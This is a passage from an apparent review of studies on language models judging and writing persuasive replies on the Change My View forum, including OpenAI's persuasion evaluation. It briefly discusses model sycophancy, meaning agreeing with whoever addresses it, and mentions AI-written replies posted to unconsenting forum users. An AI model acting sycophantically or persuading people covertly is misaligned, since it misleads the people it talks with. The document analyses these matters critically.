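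Surprise seemed to lower the odds of a delta by 11 percent. But when the researchers recorded only whether surprise was present, it raised the odds by 51 percent. They conclude that surprise helps in small amounts but hurts in larger ones. Another possibility is that surprise and curiosity usually occur together, which could make their effects hard to separate in the model.

*ARGUS* attributes its disagreement with the earlier studies mainly to scoring stories by degree. A program that only sorts comments into stories and non-stories does lose information, because it treats a borderline case like a full narrative. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the yes-or-no version of the *ARGUS* label also predicted deltas, with 86 percent higher odds of a delta for stories. Nabhani and colleagues had also already looked at how confident their program was in each label, which is a kind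 of graded measure. The two studies used different programs to detect stories, too. The earlier one looked for a sequence of events involving people, while the *ARGUS* program learned from comments on CMV itself. Running the results of both programs through the same statistical analysis would show how much this difference matters.

The choice of comments may also have produced some of the association. *ARGUS* compares winners with nearly everything else on the forum, including brief remarks that were never serious attempts to persuade. Such remarks rarely tell a story or win a delta, and adjusting for length only partly corrects for them. Arnaudo and colleagues compared winners with similar replies to the same post and found a much weaker association. Winners scored higher on vivid language and storytelling in 54.6 percent of pairs, and firsthand experience made no difference. Storytelling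 may therefore distinguish serious arguments from passing comments better than it distinguishes winning arguments from losing ones.

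## Asking language models to predict whether a reply will persuade

Most programs that look for patterns in winning replies first learn from hundreds or thousands of past deltas. Chen and colleagues skipped this training in a study they reported in August 2026. They gave eight general-purpose language models a post and a single reply, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's mind.

### Eight models in the poster's place

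In the main test, the prompt assigned the model the role of the OP and included the post's title and text. The next message contained one challenger's reply and a question about whether the model's view had changed. The model received nothing else from the discussion. It answered true or false and gave a reason. It judged the winning and losing replies of each pair separately, 6,032 replies in all, and the prompt did not mention that half of them had won a delta.

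The models' verdicts agreed only slightly with those of the real OPs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to 0.178 for the much newer GPT-5.5. Every model misjudged between 41 and 46 percent of the replies, but some erred mostly by accepting replies that had failed to persuade the OP, and others by rejecting replies that had succeeded.

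Chen and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all judgements. Half of the replies had won a delta, so doubling the share gives the error rate among winners or among losers. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rejected winners in 8.0 percent of all judgements and accepted losers in 37.6 percent, so it accepted 84 percent of the winners but also 75 percent of the losers. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 rejected most replies, including most of the winners. The table shows the rates calculated from the published errors.

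| Model and role | Winning replies accepted | Losing replies accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as OP | 84.0% | 75.2% | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as OP | 56.6% | 43.6% | 0.13 |
| GLM-4.7 as OP | 38.2% | 26.8% | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as observer | 23.6% | 17.2% | 0.06 |

The results for MiniMax-M2.5 are the least dependable, because it made the same prediction in all three runs of the test for only 58.5 percent of the replies. The other seven models were much more consistent.

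Despite their different acceptance rates, the three models playing the OP were about equally good at telling winners from losers. If the scores of winners and losers follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres is

*d* = Φ⁻¹(share of winners accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of losers accepted),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations. This gives 0.31 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 0.33 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 0.32 for GLM-4.7. What differs is how good a reply has to be before the model says yes. A distance of 0.32 would let a model pick the winner from a pair about 59 percent of the time.

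Whether a model leans towards yes or no does not seem to depend on who built it or how large it is. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B come from the same family, but the smaller model erred more often by answering yes and the larger one by answering no. GPT-5.5 leaned towards yes, and GPT-4o-mini towards no.

The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the OPs. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. The lowest figure, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, understates how similar their judgements were. Because GLM-4.7 accepted 32.5 percent of all replies and Gemini accepted 79.6 percent, their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. Their kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini accepted about 97 percent of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted, compared with about 80 percent if their verdicts had been unrelated.

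Chen and colleagues infer that language models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's. Another part of the explanation is that all eight models judged the same text with no information about the OP beyond the post, while each delta also reflects one person's tastes and what else that person had read in the thread.

### Cues that people and models share

To compare what people and models respond to, the researchers fitted one logistic regression to the real deltas and another to the verdicts of all eight models playing the OP. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

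| Feature | Real OPs | Models as OP |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different subject words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Words such as "certainly" in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (no clear effect) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

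Length was the strongest positive cue for both real OPs and the models, and links also helped with both. The clearest difference was that real OPs favoured replies that introduced words they had not used, as Tan and colleagues had found, while the models' predictions favoured replies that stayed close to the post. Repeating the post's terms may make a reply look more responsive to a reader who is checking whether it answers the post, but the OP has already thought about those terms and may have more use for something new.

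Some of the smaller differences between the models and the OPs could mislead, because the models' regression uses about 48,000 verdicts and can detect weaker effects than the OPs' regression, which uses 6,032. For example, the effect of formatting such as bullet points was statistically significant only for the models, but the estimated ratios were almost the same (1.06 for OPs and 1.05 for models).

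Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1, which was not among the models they tested, label each reply for appeals to reason, to emotion and to the speaker's credibility. Replies that combined all three did best with both people and models. They won a delta 57 percent of the time, and the models accepted 66 percent of them on average. These replies are probably also longer, so length may again explain part of their success.

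Replies that appealed only to emotion succeeded with OPs 42 percent of the time but with the models only 24 percent of the time. The gap is large, but there were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The researchers also conclude that models give too much weight to credibility, because the models accepted replies combining credibility with other appeals more often than people did. This evidence is weaker, because the models accepted more than half of all replies on average, while exactly half had won a delta. We would therefore expect the models to exceed the human rate for many kinds of reply. Credibility alone did no better with models than with people, though little more than a dozen replies relied on it.

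Agreement between models and OPs was about as low for claims of fact as for value judgements and proposals about what people or governments should do.

### Why an observer says no more often

The researchers repeated the test with the model as "an impartial external observer" who had to predict whether the reply had changed the OP's view. All eight models became more sceptical, accepting fewer winners and fewer losers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most, from accepting 80 percent of all replies to 20 percent. GLM-4.7, which had already rejected most replies when playing the OP, gave the same verdict in both roles 90 percent of the time.

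People tend to err in the other direction. Most of us think persuasive messages influence others more than they influence us, a tendency psychologists call the third-person effect.

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' shift to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. On this account, a model playing the OP gives in because the argument is addressed to it, which is not the case when it plays an observer. A simpler possibility is that the model ranks the replies in much the same order in both roles but, as an observer, requires a better reply before it says yes.

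The published figures are consistent with a change in the threshold alone. In that case, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite would have accepted as the OP every reply that it accepted as an observer. Its verdicts in the two roles would then match on the 20.4 percent of replies that it accepted both times and the 20.4 percent that it rejected both times, or 40.8 percent in total. The reported figure is 41 percent. This is only a rough check, because with such a large shift in the threshold, moderate changes in the ranking of replies would barely affect the agreement rate.

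Acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26.0 percentage points for replies that used reasoning and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for those that did not. The researchers argue that the shift was therefore not uniform, but a uniform shift can also produce unequal falls if the replies start from different levels. If the observer role divided the odds of a yes by three for every reply, replies that used only reasoning would lose 25 points from their starting level of 50.1 percent. Replies that used only emotion would lose about 15 points from 24.3 percent, and both losses would fit the reported ranges.

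The exception is replies that used emotion and credibility but no reasoning. They started at 49.1 percent and should also have lost about 25 points, but they lost less than 20. Chen and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence against a uniform shift, but it is based on at most about 85 of the 6,032 replies.

There is better evidence that something besides the threshold changed. A long post counted against the reply much less when the models were observers than when they played the OP, and the weights of most other cues moved closer to those for real people. The researchers suggest that a model playing the OP has to defend a position while assessing an argument against it, and that this distorts its judgement. A long post would make the conflict worse by giving the model more to defend.

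These results can be explained without sycophancy. Most replies on the forum fail, so an observer predicting a real outcome has good reason to answer no unless told that half of these replies succeeded. Sycophancy also does not fit well with the results for GLM-4.7, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to answer no even when the argument was addressed to them.

Small changes in the prompt's wording can move the threshold without any role-play. Arnaudo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini about the same replies twice, once without naming the forum and once after naming it and explaining the delta. With the explanation, the model accepted 43 to 46 percent of the winners, up from 37.9 percent, and 36 to 38 percent of the losers, up from 30.6 percent. Its accuracy stayed at 53.6 percent. Because the discussions are older than the model, the researchers wanted to test whether it remembered outcomes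 from its training data. Naming the forum should have made such memories easier to retrieve, so the lack of improvement suggests that the model was not relying on them.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling the models that half of the replies succeeded. If the difference between the roles then disappeared, expectations about how often people change their minds would explain it better than sycophancy would. Researchers could also ask the models for a probability instead of a yes or no, and check whether they rank the replies differently in the two roles.

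### Scoring six strategies before judging

A yes-or-no answer may hide some of what a model can detect. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (January 2026), Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues tried to get better judgements by having the model analyse each text before scoring it. They used the 807 held-out pairs from Tan and colleagues.

They first showed the models both texts together and asked which was more persuasive. All four models tested this way strongly favoured whichever text came second. The models were right 78 to 85 percent of the time when the winner came second and only 31 to 38 percent of the time when it came first. A bias this large could have affected the 82 percent that Hoang and colleagues reported, depending on how the replies were ordered.

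The researchers therefore had the models score each text separately, from 1 to 10, and took the higher-scoring text as the prediction. Accuracy was between 54 and 57 percent when the models were given only the text, and between 59 and 62 percent when they were also given the original post. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others.

Their own method, Multi-Strategy Persuasion Scoring, adds a list of six persuasion strategies:

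- attacking someone's reputation instead of addressing the topic
- justification, which supports a statement with an explanation or an appeal
- simplification, which makes a problem look simpler than it is
- distraction from the main topic
- a call to act or think in a certain way
- manipulative wording, such as loaded or exaggerated language

For each of the six strategies, the model first writes an analysis of the text's strengths and weaknesses and of whether the text uses that strategy. In a second step, it reads this analysis and rates from 1 to 10 how persuasive the text is overall, not how much it uses the strategy. Each text therefore gets six ratings of its overall persuasiveness, each after a different analysis.

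Labruna and colleagues turned the ratings into a prediction in two ways. The simpler way was to choose the text with the higher average across the six ratings. They also trained a small neural network on past pairs to predict the winner from the ratings, their average and their spread.

| Model | Best plain prompt | Six ratings, averaged | Six ratings, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
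| Gemma-3-12B | 60.7% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 62.0% | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 61.5% | 61.8% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 60.4% | 60.6% | 64.5% |

The averaged ratings beat the best plain prompt for four of the five models, but by at most two points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The trained network did better than every plain prompt, but it had learned from thousands of past outcomes, which the plain prompts did not use. A fairer comparison would train a similar network on the plain prompts' scores and word count.

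Averaging alone might have produced some of the gain, because an average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating. To test this, the researchers averaged six ratings from prompts that were at least as long but asked for a general analysis of persuasiveness before each rating, without mentioning strategies. Accuracy fell to between 57.5 and 60.6 percent for the four models tested. The list of strategies therefore seems to help some models, although for Gemini-1.5-Flash the difference was only 0.1 points with the simple average.

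The best result may or may not beat word count, depending on how much text the models saw. Labruna and colleagues describe the texts as whole lines of argument. With complete exchanges, always choosing the longer text is right about 66 percent of the time, which is better than every figure in the table. If the models saw only the opening replies, choosing the longer text would be right about 60 percent of the time, and o3 with the trained network would beat that by four or five points.

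Most of the models did better on posts about food, culture, religion and ethics than on posts about politics, economics, gender and minority rights. The researchers suggest that persuasion strategies work less well on polarised subjects. But accuracy measures how well a model can tell a persuasive reply from an unpersuasive one, not how often people change their minds. With about 170 to 230 pairs per subject, many of the differences could also be due to chance.

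### Forecasting an unfinished discussion

In May 2026, Freeborn and colleagues reported how well language models that see a discussion only up to a random point predict whether the OP will change their mind.

The procedure comes from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, in which Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) used it to forecast outcomes such as whether negotiations would end in a deal or whether a disagreement between Wikipedia editors would turn into personal attacks. Nobody can predict such outcomes with certainty, so the researchers wanted models to give realistic probabilities.

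A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, if it gives each of a set of discussions a 70 percent chance of ending in a delta, about 70 percent of them should. But calibrated forecasts are not always useful. If four out of ten discussions end in a delta, a forecaster that always says 40 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts do not show which discussions are more likely to end in one.

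The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and telling apart the discussions that end in a delta from those that don't. If four of ten discussions end in a delta, a forecaster who gives each one a 40 percent chance is calibrated, but is off by 0.6 on the four successes and by 0.4 on the six failures, for a score of (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16)/10 = 0.24. Another forecaster gives 80 percent to five discussions, four of which end in a delta, and 0 percent to the other five, none of which do. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has a lower score of (4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64)/10 = 0.08.

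The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a simple reference, here one that always forecasts the overall rate of deltas:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

The better forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.24, or about 0.67. A skill of 0 means the forecasts are no better than the reference, and a negative skill means they are worse.

Freeborn and colleagues used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They prompted the model to think step by step and answer from 1 to 10, then converted the answer *k* to a probability of (*k* − 1)/9. They also tested adjusted forecasts. Sicilia and colleagues' adjustment method converts a probability to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by one number to make it more or less extreme, subtracts another to correct any lean towards yes or no, and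 converts the result back to a probability. Both numbers come from a small set of discussions with known outcomes.

| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, adjusted | Skill, raw | Skill, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.236 | −0.222 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.312 | 0.238 | −0.350 | −0.030 |

The raw forecasts scored worse than answering 50 percent every time, which always scores 0.25. The adjustment helped a lot, but the skill scores stayed slightly negative, so a forecaster who knew only how often discussions ended in a delta would have done at least as well without reading any of them.

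The F1 scores rose from 0.637 to 0.765 for the smaller model and from 0.555 to 0.776 for the larger one, but this may be only because the adjustment pushed most forecasts above 50 percent. The skill scores imply a Brier score of about 0.231 for the reference, which fits a delta rate of about 64 percent (or 36 percent, though the F1 scores make that less likely). At a rate of 64 percent, always predicting a delta would give an F1 of about 0.78, close to both models' scores after the adjustment.

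The point where a discussion is cut off also gives a clue to its full length. In Sicilia and colleagues' procedure, the cut can fall after any turn from the second to the last but one, with equal probability. A discussion of 6 turns can therefore end after turn 2, 3, 4 or 5, and one of 22 turns after any turn from 2 to 21. If a model is shown ten turns, they must come from the longer discussion. Three turns could come from either, but a cut after turn 3 has a 1 in 4 chance in the short discussion and only a 1 in 20 chance in the long one. If both lengths are equally common, the odds are then five to one that the discussion is the short one.

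The length of a discussion is related to its outcome. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh found that threads with a delta tended to be longer, while Tan and colleagues found that very long exchanges between one challenger and the OP almost never succeeded. A program that only counted the visible turns might therefore forecast somewhat better than chance. Comparing the models with such a program would show how much their forecasts depend on the arguments, but Freeborn and colleagues do not report this comparison.

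### What the rhetorical strategies add

Freeborn and colleagues also wanted to know whether describing a challenger's tactics would improve the forecasts. They had a language model name each reply's tactics in a word or two, which produced more than 1,700 different phrases. A model grouped the phrases, the researchers revised the groups into ten strategies, and the model then marked each strategy as present or absent in every reply.

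They fitted three logistic regressions to these labels. The first used only the strategies, the second added the model's forecast, and the third multiplied each strategy by the forecast, so that a strategy could matter more in some discussions than in others. The third did best. The researchers say the strategies markedly improved prediction, but they give no Brier scores for the regressions, so it is unclear whether any of them beat the simple reference. The next table lists the coefficients from the third regression.

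| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concession or compromise | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Showing empathy | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Appeals to expertise or sources | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional or manipulative language | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting limits or exceptions | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Redefining terms or the issue | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Offering another point of view | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Logic and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
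| Direct challenge to the OP's reasoning | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflection or change of subject | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

Of the strategies, only concession and empathy had a clear positive association with a delta. Logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative association. The regression also includes interaction terms between the strategies and the forecast, so the signs of these associations are easier to interpret than their sizes.

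In a companion paper, Freeborn and colleagues illustrate concession with an OP who thought a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one that paid less. One challenger began with "The problem with that line of thinking" and did not succeed. Another began with "Beyond a point you are right", agreed that going from a very low salary to a comfortable one would make most people happier, then argued that extra money matters less after that. The second challenger's thread earned a delta.

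The companion paper attributes the difference to background beliefs. Two people can interpret the same evidence differently because they disagree about something else, such as whether its source is reliable. Suppose they agree that a claim is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is reliable and 30 percent likely if it is not. If one thinks the source is 80 percent likely to be reliable and the other thinks 20 percent, they will put the claim at 78 and 42 percent. If their estimates for the source move to 70 and 40 percent, the gap between their estimates for the claim shrinks from 36 points to 18. On this theory, a concession helps because it establishes agreement on such background questions, which makes the evidence that follows easier to accept.

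The theory is plausible, but the regression does not test it. The researchers acknowledge that politeness, reply length or topic might also explain the pattern. The label for reasoning and evidence may also be a poor measure, since it can include replies that mention evidence without using it well. The researchers checked the labels on 200 replies by hand and found the concession and direct challenge labels convincing, and the empathy labels somewhat less so.

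Concession and empathy may predict success without causing it. Challengers probably concede more when an OP argues reasonably, and reasonable OPs may be more willing to award a delta. The empathy label includes expressions of gratitude, which are likely to appear once a conversation is going well.

Arnaudo and colleagues compared matched opening replies to the same post and found instead that those with outside evidence were more likely to persuade, while concession and empathy made no clear difference.

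Comparing matched pairs of opening replies to the same post controls for topic and for how the conversation has developed, but not for length, which could make evidence look more helpful than it is. Freeborn and colleagues include later replies, where concessions have more to respond to, but their comparison mixes OPs and topics. The matched pairs are probably the better guide for someone deciding how to open an argument. They suggest that conceding a point does less to distinguish successful replies from unsuccessful ones, not that it does any harm.

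### Results for newer models

Stronger models have come out since, but as of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on predicting CMV deltas for models newer than GPT-5.5.

The existing tests suggest that better models do somewhat better, but not consistently. In Chen and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 54 percent for GPT-4o-mini to about 59 percent for GPT-5.5. With the averaged strategy ratings, o3 did slightly worse than Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model. In the forecasting test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version before adjustment and about the same afterwards. These models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current model would forecast.

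## Having language models write replies for human raters

A language model that is poor at picking out persuasive replies might still write them well. OpenAI tested its own models' writing with an evaluation called ChangeMyView and published results between September 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI (2024) described the procedure in the system card, or safety report, for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before answering.

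### How OpenAI ran the test

The procedure has five steps, which OpenAI repeated in later cards:

1. Collect existing posts from CMV.
2. Collect persuasive replies written by people, to serve as the baseline.
3. Ask the models to write replies that would persuade the OP.
4. Show human evaluators a post with either a human or a model reply, and have them grade its persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
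5. Gather 3,000 of these ratings and compare the scores of human and model replies.

OpenAI's sample post argues that guests should take their shoes off by default, because it is polite, shoes carry dirt, and hosts feel awkward asking. A model might answer that some guests need their shoes for medical reasons. An evaluator would read both and grade the reply.

The final score is the persuasiveness percentile. If *M* is the rating of a randomly chosen model reply and *H* the rating of a randomly chosen human reply, then

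percentile = 100 × P(*M* > *H*).

This is the same calculation as the AUC except for the treatment of ties, and it compares model replies with human ones instead of successful replies with unsuccessful ones. OpenAI suggests reading the result roughly as a model's percentile among humans, and places "clear superhuman performance" above the 95th percentile.

OpenAI does not describe the evaluators, print the rubric or give the number of ratings for each model. It also does not say whether the evaluators knew that a machine had written some of the replies.

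### The scores from 2024 and 2025

The September 2024 card has exact figures. OpenAI tested the two new models both with and without the usual safety training.

| Model | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | – | 50.2 |
| o1-mini | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 75.7 | 81.8 |

OpenAI gives only ranges in the text of later cards. In the December card for the full o1 model, OpenAI (2024) put GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1 all at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. In January, OpenAI (2025) gave the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and the new o3-mini. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February for a model that searches the web and writes long reports, repeats the range.

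Press coverage of the test reported a larger rise, from the 38th percentile for GPT-3.5 to the 77th for o1-mini. The corresponding figures in the September card are 50.2 and about 69. The press figures may come from the bar charts in a later card.

The score for o1-mini rose from about 69 in the September card to around 80 or more in the December card. OpenAI warns in the December card that results may differ slightly from September's because it used a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but this does not explain a rise of ten points or more for o1-mini. Chance is not a good explanation either. If OpenAI had divided 3,000 ratings evenly among the six model versions and the human replies, each would have about 430, and each percentile would have a margin of error of around three points. The evaluators or the human replies may have changed between the two rounds.

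Comparisons within a single card are therefore safer than comparisons between cards. The September figures show a large gap between GPT-3.5 and the three later models. They show no further rise from GPT-4o to o3-mini, though a range ten points wide could hide one.

As a check, OpenAI ran a second test in which people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages written by different models. In September, the top three models ranked in the same order on both tests: o1-preview with safety training, GPT-4o, then o1-preview without it. OpenAI took this as a sign that the tests were robust. However, GPT-4o beat o1-preview and o1 on the political messages in December, and o1 beat GPT-4o in January. OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o in the meantime, so the order among its best models depended partly on which version of GPT-4o it tested.

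### What a percentile can hide

An invented example shows how the score works. Suppose the evaluators gave these ratings:

| Rating | Model replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% |

In 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of random pairings, the model's reply is rated 4 and the human's is rated 3 or 2. In another 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent, the model's reply is rated 3 and the human's is rated 2. The model's reply is therefore rated higher 54 percent of the time. The two replies tie in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 34 percent of pairings, and the human's reply is rated higher in the remaining 12 percent.

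OpenAI's definition, taken literally, puts this model at the 54th percentile. Counting a tie as half a win, as statisticians usually do, would put it at the 71st. OpenAI does not say which rule it used, and ties are bound to be common with only five possible ratings.

The score that would show a model is no better than people also depends on how ties count. If the model replies had exactly the same ratings as the human replies in the table, the score would be 50 if ties counted as half a win, but 33 if only outright wins counted. GPT-3.5's score of 50.2 could therefore mean either that it matched the human replies or that it was clearly ahead of them.

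In the example, the model replies average 3.6, only 0.6 points more than the human replies. The percentile depends on how often the model scores higher, not by how much. It can also be high when the best human replies are better than anything the model writes. If every model reply got a 4, while 80 percent of human replies got a 3 and 20 percent got a 5, the model would be at the 80th percentile and its average would again be only 0.6 points higher, but one human reply in five would beat all of its replies.

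This may explain an apparent contradiction in the system cards. OpenAI described the arguments of o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini as "similarly persuasive to human-written text" and added that these models did not outperform top human writers. A score above 80 seems too high for that description, but both could be right if the models were consistently good and seldom outstanding. The average ratings would help settle this, but OpenAI does not report them.

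OpenAI's percentile compares replies, and one user's replies can rank at different levels. The percentile is also easy to misread as a comparison with users, as in the title of Kowatek's repost of a news article, *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

A five-point scale also makes the 95th percentile very hard to pass. Even if every model reply got a 5, it would only tie with human replies that also got a 5. If only outright wins count, the model would then pass the 95th percentile only if fewer than 5 percent of the human replies got a 5. If ties count as half a win, the share would have to be below 10 percent. It could easily be higher among human replies chosen because they were persuasive. OpenAI's failure to find clearly superhuman persuasion may therefore be partly due to the scale.

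### Judging a reply without holding the view

OpenAI measures how persuasive a reply seems to an onlooker, since the evaluators are not the OP and need not hold the view that the reply attacks. Someone who has always kept their shoes on indoors can give the reply about medical reasons a 5 without changing their mind.

The ratings a model's replies get may be quite different from how well they persuade. The military reservists who rated CMV comments for Guo and colleagues, also from 1 to 5, scored those that had won a delta only about a quarter of a point higher than the others. If onlookers barely distinguish replies that changed the OP's mind from replies that didn't, a model can get the highest ratings without persuading many OPs.

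It is also unclear how good the human replies were. OpenAI says in its list of steps that it collected "persuasive" human responses, but it defines the percentile by comparison with a "randomly selected human response". It probably drew at random from the persuasive replies it had collected, but it does not say whether "persuasive" means that a reply won a delta, received many upvotes or seemed persuasive to someone at OpenAI. A random sample of all replies on the forum would be much easier to beat, since only about 1 percent of them win a delta.

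The reservists' ratings give a rough idea of how much this matters. If ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point, a model at the 80th percentile against replies without a delta would be at about the 75th against replies with one, which average 0.24 points higher. The difference would be larger if the random sample included jokes and passing remarks not meant as arguments.

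The human replies may also be at a disadvantage. People wrote them for one particular OP, sometimes after reading what others had said, but the evaluators read them outside their threads. The models were told to be persuasive, and no length limit appears in the cards. Longer replies tend to win deltas on CMV, and they may impress evaluators too. OpenAI reports neither the length of the replies nor any adjustment for it.

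The models may even have seen the discussions before. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) mentions that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. A model trained on an old thread could reuse the argument that won the delta there. In the deep research card, OpenAI discusses whether the model could have encountered the answers to several other tests beforehand, but it doesn't discuss this for the Change My View test.

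Despite these weaknesses, the test has an advantage over the forum's own data, because differences in the ratings should come from the text and the evaluators' tastes. On CMV, a good reply can fail because it arrived on the second day or because the OP had already read the same point. In OpenAI's test, an evaluator reads every rated reply, and no reply benefits from being early or from its author's delta count. The test also does not expose the forum's users to AI-written replies. The forum's moderators, who objected when University of Zurich researchers posted such replies to real users, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects".

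### Why OpenAI ran the test and then dropped it

OpenAI used the test to check whether its models were dangerously persuasive. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it decides whether a model is safe to develop and release, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each risk from low to critical and could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. A model rated critical for persuasion, in the wording Kowatek reproduces, could convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest.

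OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered several results, including the percentile, when it set the rating. In two of the other tests, models tried to talk GPT-4o into donating money or saying a secret codeword. The group rated persuasion medium in all four cards.

The test is easier to defend as a warning signal than as a measure of how many people a model would persuade. If models had written clearly worse replies than Reddit users, OpenAI would have had less reason to worry about written propaganda. A sudden, large lead by one model over the others would have been a reason to investigate. Neither use requires the evaluators to hold the view being challenged. The difficulty of passing the 95th percentile is a more serious flaw here, because it could prevent the test from giving a warning.

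In its February 2025 deep research card, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because the real risk depends both on the ability to write persuasive content and on whether someone tailors it to its readers, spreads it widely and keeps presenting it to them over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. A test in which evaluators read a single reply doesn't measure tailoring, spread, repeated exposure or emotional dependence. OpenAI also noted that the deep research model wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, so a high percentile did not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

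Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not say which ones it fails. The February remarks suggest that "measurable" could be one of them, since that criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm.

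OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage policies. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it does not yet track but continues to study. The objection has some force, since the weaknesses of this test were a reason to build a better one. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, but the framework no longer requires it to measure persuasion before a release.

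OpenAI's reporting on o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the new version, covered the three tracked categories but not persuasion. The published percentiles appear to end with deep research, so they don't cover the much stronger models released since. The finding that no model was clearly superhuman dates from the same period as those percentiles. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises a later study with a different design, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

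### Trust, knowledge and similarity in model replies

OpenAI's scores do not show what the evaluators liked about the models' replies. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, compared the social signals in human and model replies. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reach agreement by building shared knowledge, trust and mutual understanding, as well as by exchanging reasons.

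The researchers took 13,504 posts on social and political topics from the Winning Arguments corpus. They added the sentence "You have one chance to change my view" to each post and collected one reply from each of three models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, all of which were already dated when the study came out. They then used the same kind of program as Monti and colleagues, which checks a text for nine signals. These include "knowledge", which means exchanging information, "similarity", which means shared interests or outlooks, and "trust", which means a willingness to rely on someone else's judgement.

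Nearly all the model replies expressed trust, the second rarest signal in human replies that had won a delta. The program may have detected trust largely because model replies often began with stock phrases like "I understand your perspective", which the researchers give as an example of trust. Such polite phrases don't show much willingness to rely on the OP's judgement.

Knowledge and similarity were the signals most strongly associated with winning a delta, and the models expressed both less often than successful challengers did:

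| Signal | Odds in winning human replies, compared with other human replies | Odds in model replies, compared with winning human replies |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 84% higher | 47% lower |
| Similarity | 58% higher | 39% lower |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 0.98 for knowledge (1.84 × 0.53) and about 0.96 for similarity (1.58 × 0.61). Both products are close to 1, so by this measure the models conveyed both about as often as unsuccessful challengers did.

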